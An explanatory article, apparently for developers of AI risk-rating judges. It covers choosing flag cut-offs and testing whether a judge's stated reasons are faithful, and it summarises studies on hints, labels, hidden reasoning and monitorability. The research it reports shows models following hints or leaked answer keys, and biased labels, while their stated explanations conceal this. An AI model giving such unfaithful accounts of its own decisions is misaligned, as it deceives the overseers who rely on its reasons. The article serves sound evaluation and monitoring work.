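If missing a dangerous action is 50 times as bad as checking a harmless one, the judge should flag any action whose probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. A judge that is 70% confident an action is safe has given it a 30% chance of being dangerous, so it should flag that action.

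A developer who has only the levels can count errors at each possible cut-off. Suppose people have labelled 100 dangerous actions and 1,000 harmless ones using the policy's definitions. The figures are again invented, and the last two columns apply the test results to 10,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous:

| Send to a person | Dangerous flagged in test | Harmless flagged in test | Flags per 10,000 actions | Share correct |
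|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical only | 60 | 1 | 16 | 38% |
| High and critical | 90 | 10 | 109 | 8% |
| Medium and above | 98 | 80 | 809 | 1% |

A team that can check 150 actions a day would choose the middle row. It could also automatically block actions rated critical while a person decides on those rated high.

The test set has to be large enough to support the choice of cut-off. If the judge catches 9 of 10 dangerous cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to between 83% and 94%. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes even more cases, because one false alarm in 1,000 harmless actions could mean a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 56 in 10,000. The team should choose the cut-off on one part of the labelled cases, check it on the rest, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

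Once the judge is in use, people will see the false alarms but not the misses. In the example of 10,000 actions, the judge leaves 9,891 unflagged and only one of them is dangerous, so a random check of 100 of them would find it about 1% of the time. To keep measuring recall, the team has to add known incidents and planted dangerous cases to the judge's inputs.

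## Does the stated reason report what produced the level?

When a judge gets a level wrong, the developer usually reads the stated reason to find out why. Suppose the judge blocks a harmless post, and the stated reason is that the post compares a group of people to animals. The developer may then rewrite the rule on such comparisons. But if the block was really due to the author's dialect, the judge will keep blocking harmless posts in that dialect and giving plausible reasons for it.

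A reason is plausible if it reads as a good justification, and faithful if it reports the features of the case that produced the level. The reason in this example is plausible but unfaithful. A reader can judge plausibility from the text, but faithfulness depends on how the model arrived at the level, which the text may not show. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites research in which readers failed to identify the causal relations behind the text that models generate while reasoning. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the level changes too.

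### Three tests on one request

In this invented example, an AI agent asks to upload a spreadsheet to a server outside the company. A note on the request mentions that an intern started the task, although company policy treats all staff alike. The judge rates the request high risk because "the file contains customer addresses and would leave the company". Levels can vary between runs, so the developer runs each version 20 times:

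| Version | Rated high |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18 of 20 |
| "Intern" changed to "engineer" | 7 of 20 |
| Reason replaced with "the file contains only public prices" | 17 of 20 |
| Customer addresses deleted from the file | 16 of 20 |

The first test changes a cue, a detail that should make no difference to the rating. Changing "intern" to "engineer" removed most of the high ratings, yet none of the judge's reasons mentioned the intern.

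The second test alters the reason and has the judge generate the level again. It works only when the reason comes before the level. Here the level hardly changed, which suggests that it didn't depend on the reason. But the judge still had the addresses in the file, so it may have correctly relied on them instead of a false reason. Cutting the original reason short avoids this problem.

The third test removes a feature that the reason cites. Deleting the addresses made little difference, so the judge didn't need them to rate the request high. The reason also cites the outside server, which may have been enough by itself. The developer could check this by trying an internal server, and then removing both features at once.

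Given these results, the developer should start with the note about the intern and leave the rule on customer addresses unchanged. Passing the first test covers only the cue that was tested. The judge's risk level might stay the same regardless of who started a task but still change with the name of the file.

### From misleading prompts to reasoning models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts how researchers developed these tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used the first kind, adding misleading features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. They found that models followed these features but never mentioned them in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used the second kind on Claude models, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially between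 tasks. A result from one task may therefore not hold for another.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a leaked key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length isn't a sign that an explanation discloses what influenced the answer. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

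Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so no single figure describes reasoning models in general. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 35.5% when it was based on the model's own supposed earlier answer.

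These percentages are less precise than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two models could come from the classification method. For hints based on an expert's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.06).

### Judges that return a choice and a reason

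*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a JSON risk assessment. Six models compared two answers to a question, or two short stories, and returned an object containing their choice of the better one and a brief reason. The prompt also gave each text an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

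*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version with two judges, shows how large the effect could be. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times in 100 when that answer was labelled with the date 2025, and 42 times when it was labelled 1950. The labels must have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. GPT-4o never mentioned a date in its reasons, but praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

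In the larger study, these were the results for stories. "Shift" is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label:

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
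| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The percentages cover all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change, where a faithful judge could leave the label out. But that can't explain why Claude 3 Haiku's reasons never mentioned the date, since its choices shifted by 71 points.

Some judges mentioned the date more often on factual questions. Qwen3 did so in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 46%, though their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. So whether a reason mentions a cue doesn't show whether the cue affected the choice.

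All six judges are now old, and each result is based on 100 pairs. A judge could also fairly use the date when assessing a factual answer, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But if that was why a judge used the date, its stated reason should have included it.

### Changing only the labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* also examines whether the explanation changes when the verdict stays the same. It builds a dataset of 1,000 summaries and uses five small open models as judges. Each judge made 1,000 comparisons, giving a verdict and an explanation of two to four sentences for each. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither deserved to win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

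The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 had the label of a language model and summary 2 that of a traditional summarising program.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the flipped labels first, then the "true" ones after the judge had given a verdict.

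"Truth" is a misleading name for the pairs of paraphrases, because no traditional program wrote either summary. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 when it gave a verdict directly. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
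| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Irrelevant labels clearly changed the verdicts. Every judge split its choices fairly evenly without them, but three chose summary 1 every time with the "true" labels.

The paper's explanation for this is the content of the labels, but the results in the Flip column don't fit it. If the judges favoured summaries labelled as a language model's, they should have moved to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. All five still favoured summary 1. Having any labels at all may have pushed them towards the first summary. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet in the reveal, when the second set replaced the first, they changed about four verdicts in five. The correction may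 have acted as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The paper's own score for these shifts hides their size. It divides the gain for the summary that the labels favour by all the gains:

```
anchoring = gain for favoured summary
            / (gain for favoured + gain for other + gain for ties)
```

The raw counts are a better guide than the score, which includes only increases. These judges never declared a tie when they gave a verdict directly, so one summary's gain was always the other's loss, and the score can only be 0 or 1. Llama's shift of 39 points under the "true" labels and Zephyr's of 49 both score 1. The paper also defines the favoured summary under flipped labels in two contradictory ways.

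#### Explanations when the verdict stayed the same

To see whether the labels altered the explanations, the paper took cases where the verdict was the same with and without them. It turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the two:

```
explanation drift = (1 - cosine similarity) / 2
```

Identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. The paper reports a drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all the judges and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But under this formula, those figures correspond to a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62, and two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should have a similarity well above zero. The published figures probably come from a different calculation, so they can't show how much the explanations changed.

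A second measure scored each explanation 1 if it was closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges 0.10 or less. The paper describes Mistral's explanations as the most aligned with the labels, but an average of 0.43 means that more than half of them were closer to the other label. The paper gives no comparable scores for explanations written without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels caused these results.

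The paper therefore provides good evidence that labels change verdicts, but little evidence that they change explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues' simple count of mentions is more convincing on the second point.

#### Stability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is hard to test directly, so the paper tests for cue invariance instead. If the text stays the same, changing the cue should change neither the verdict nor the measured properties of the explanation:

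```
P(verdict | text, cue) = P(verdict | text)
average property of explanation, given text and cue
  = average property of explanation, given text
```

That is a sensible aim for a judge, but a faithful explanation can fail the second condition. If "intern" raises a rating from medium to high, a faithful reason has to mention the intern, so the reason changes too. A judge whose ratings and reasons never change can still be unfaithful, for instance if it cites the same irrelevant rule every time. The paper calls cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

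### Writing the evidence down first

In the paper's remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with quoted words. It may not edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, adds up the scores and writes a justification that refers to the notes.

The paper compares this with a simpler method that tells the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. This table gives the number of ties per 1,000 comparisons, first without labels and then with the "true" ones. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal, this time with the notes.

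| Judge | Ties with criteria only | Ties with notes first | Changed after reveal, notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 840 → 215 | 937 → 925 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 804 → 198 | 924 → 920 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 710 → 76 | 824 → 825 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 728 → 103 | 885 → 872 | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 735 → 128 | 897 → 895 | 15% |

Criteria alone helped only until the labels appeared. The judges then changed most of their ties to a choice, usually summary 1. When the judges had the notes, the labels made almost no difference.

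The notes also made the judges less sensitive to style. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a direct verdict, 9 to 14 with criteria only, and at most 2 with notes. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. A list of criteria alone can evidently make judges more sensitive to style, perhaps because it gives them more ways to reward length or confidence.

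These are large improvements, but a tie was the right answer for nearly all of these pairs. The paper reports no separate test of whether a judge with notes still picks the better summary when one is better. Its results come from one run per condition on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it gives no confidence intervals.

A risk judge rates one case instead of choosing between two, and it can't declare a tie. The nearest equivalent would be to rate every case medium, which would be stable but useless. Cues also probably affect the rating of a clear threat less than they affect a choice between two nearly equal summaries. A developer should therefore test cues on borderline cases, where a small influence can change the level.

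The remedy transfers fairly easily. In a first request, the judge quotes the words that might break a rule and names the rule, without giving a level. A second request contains only these notes and the definitions of the levels, and asks for the level. The second answer can't depend directly on anything missing from the notes, such as the word "intern". The paper's prompt is weaker here because it still includes the summaries and labels and merely tells the judge to use the notes.

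Even so, the cue can affect which notes the judge writes. The judge might note more problems when a request comes from an intern, so the developer should also remove irrelevant details before the first request to the judge. If the notes miss a threat, the judge can't catch it in the second request. Before adopting the notes, the developer needs to count missed dangers with and without them.

### Can another model check the reason?

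A team with thousands of ratings might ask a second model whether each reason is faithful. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested how well models check written reasoning. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and replaced one step in each with a plausible step that didn't follow. They also made versions with some of the middle steps missing. These are the results for three checkers, in per cent:

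| Checker | Bad steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Bad step located in full solution | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The first two columns come from showing the checker one step and everything before it. DeepSeek caught the most bad steps but also flagged almost three in ten correct ones. If one step in ten were bad, only about 26% of its flags would be right, compared with about 50% of o4-mini's. When the checkers had to search full solutions, even o4-mini flagged 40.4% of the ones with no error.

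The checkers were worse at noticing omissions. With 70% of the middle steps removed, they gave the solutions average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.2 from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had access to the missing steps. This result is more worrying for a risk judge, because an unfaithful reason typically leaves something out. The bad steps that o4-mini missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, and a reason for a risk level usually contains none.

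Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that each step follows and the solution is complete. A reason can meet both conditions without having had any part in the rating, so better checkers wouldn't solve the problem. In the upload example, it follows that sending customer addresses to an outside server is risky, even if that reasoning played no part in the rating.

*RealGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier with a separate decoder that writes explanations for auditors. A checker model then predicts the safety label from the explanation. In one example, the classifier wrongly labels a response unharmful, and the decoder explains that the response contains no harmful content. A checker that relied on this explanation would predict the same wrong label. The prompt also lets the checker consult the original conversation, which could expose the mistake, but that would show only that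 the explanation was false, not what produced the label.

A model can also check its own reasons. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) asks a model to decide whether a text is toxic and to give sufficient reasons for its decision. A later prompt shows the model its reasons and asks whether any more are needed. If it adds one, its first list was incomplete by its own standard. But a model can pass this check by leaving out the same cue both times. In one of the paper's examples, a small Llama model refused to assess a toxic text, so there were no stated reasons to check.

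#### Grading reasons for quality

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explained in JSON what makes a type of business a low or high risk for payment companies. They then graded their own and each other's explanations from 0 to 10 for accuracy, rationale quality, consistency, completeness and practical usefulness.

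The five criteria do not include faithfulness, and the study could not have measured it, because the prompt supplied five risk levels and the models wrote a justification for each. There was no earlier rating for a justification to explain. A high grade means the text is a good account of that level of risk. Some models' choice of example businesses also reflected some knowledge of real risk, since the rankings from four models correlated with payment data at 0.56 to 0.77.

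The models also scored the explanations 0.46 points higher on average than 26 experts from the payments industry did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own explanations 0.77 and 0.71 points above the average from the other models, while GPT-5.1 and Claude scored theirs about 0.3 below it. Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced these biases by only about a quarter. A developer who has a judge grade its own reasons may therefore get an inflated score that has nothing to do with what produced the levels.

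### The short reason and the hidden reasoning behind it

A cue that is missing from the stated reason may appear in the model's hidden reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts for the 12 open-weight models, whose reasoning is available to read. He took 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

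| | Hint in visible answer | No hint in visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint in hidden reasoning** | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| **No hint in hidden reasoning** | 48 | 1,236 |

In 55.4% of cases, the hint appeared only in the hidden reasoning. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The hint appeared in none of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but it appeared in the hidden reasoning for 93.0% of them.

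In most of the cases from the models with the largest gaps, the visible answer was a single letter with no reason, so the 55.4% figure does not mean that 55.4% of stated reasons conceal something. In one example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that answer A was correct, noticed that the supposed answer key gave C, decided to go with C, and returned only "C", without mentioning the hint or any of its other reasoning.

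The search method probably also widened the gap. Its keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning but hardly ever in a one-letter answer. Some models would also have given the same wrong answer without the hint, so they had no influence to report.

Fewer cases include a written justification, but they are more relevant to a reason field. In one, a question about urinary infections in people with diabetes came with a hint pointing to the wrong answer, D. In its hidden reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports answer B. In its visible answer, it chose D and explained that diabetes dilutes the urine, so fewer minerals build up on a catheter. That explanation appeared nowhere in the hidden reasoning. A reader who saw only the visible answer would have seen no sign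 that the model had followed a hint.

On another question, however, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its answer came from the hint about "unauthorized access to the answer key database". Young found examples like these by reading more than 60 cases, but doesn't report how often models invented a justification.

Comparing a risk judge's stated reason with its hidden reasoning can show where the two disagree. If the hidden reasoning is mostly about the intern but the reason field cites only customer addresses, the developer knows to test whether mentioning the intern changes the risk level. But as Young points out, the hidden reasoning is also generated text, not a direct record of the computation behind the answer. In 11.8% of his cases, the hint appeared in neither text. Developers who use a hosted model usually can't make this comparison.

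### Can an incomplete reason still be useful?

Some researchers reply that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young attributes this view to Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Meek and colleagues likewise distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can detect what matters from the reasoning. If a judge writes that it is approving an upload because the user seems impatient, the developer has learned something important, even if the explanation is incomplete.

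The evidence supports this reply better for hidden reasoning than for short reasons. In Young's cases, words connected with the hint appeared in 87.8% of the hidden reasoning but only 32.8% of the visible answers. In Marioriyad and colleagues' story tests, which used a real reason field, the average across all cues was about 2%.

The presence of a cue in the visible answer is more informative than its absence. The hidden reasoning mentioned the hint in 98.6% of cases where the visible answer did, but also in 82% of cases where the visible answer didn't. These rates apply only to cases where the model gave the answer that the hint suggested, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary reason is incomplete. A model can also mention a cue that hardly affects its choices, as Qwen3's remarks about ethnicity show.

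Whether a model mentions a cue may also depend on whether the cue does harm. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The high rate for harmful hints is encouraging for anyone watching for bad influences, but a cue that helps in testing can do harm later. For example, if most of the dangerous uploads in a test set came from new accounts, a judge could get good results by rating new accounts high without ever mentioning account age, and this shortcut would fail when an attacker used an old account.

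Yanda Chen and colleagues found a low rate of admission after reinforcement learning, which is a more serious objection to the reply. If a company trained a risk judge on its own labels and the judge learned a shortcut, the reasons it gave might be least informative about that shortcut.

A developer can look for such a shortcut without reading any reasoning, by changing the suspected cue and comparing the levels. Suppose the developer runs each of 200 borderline requests twice without changes, and the level differs between runs for 10 of them. If it differs for 34 when the second run changes only the account's age, the age probably affects the level. The developer can then check how many of those 34 pairs of reasons mention the account's age.
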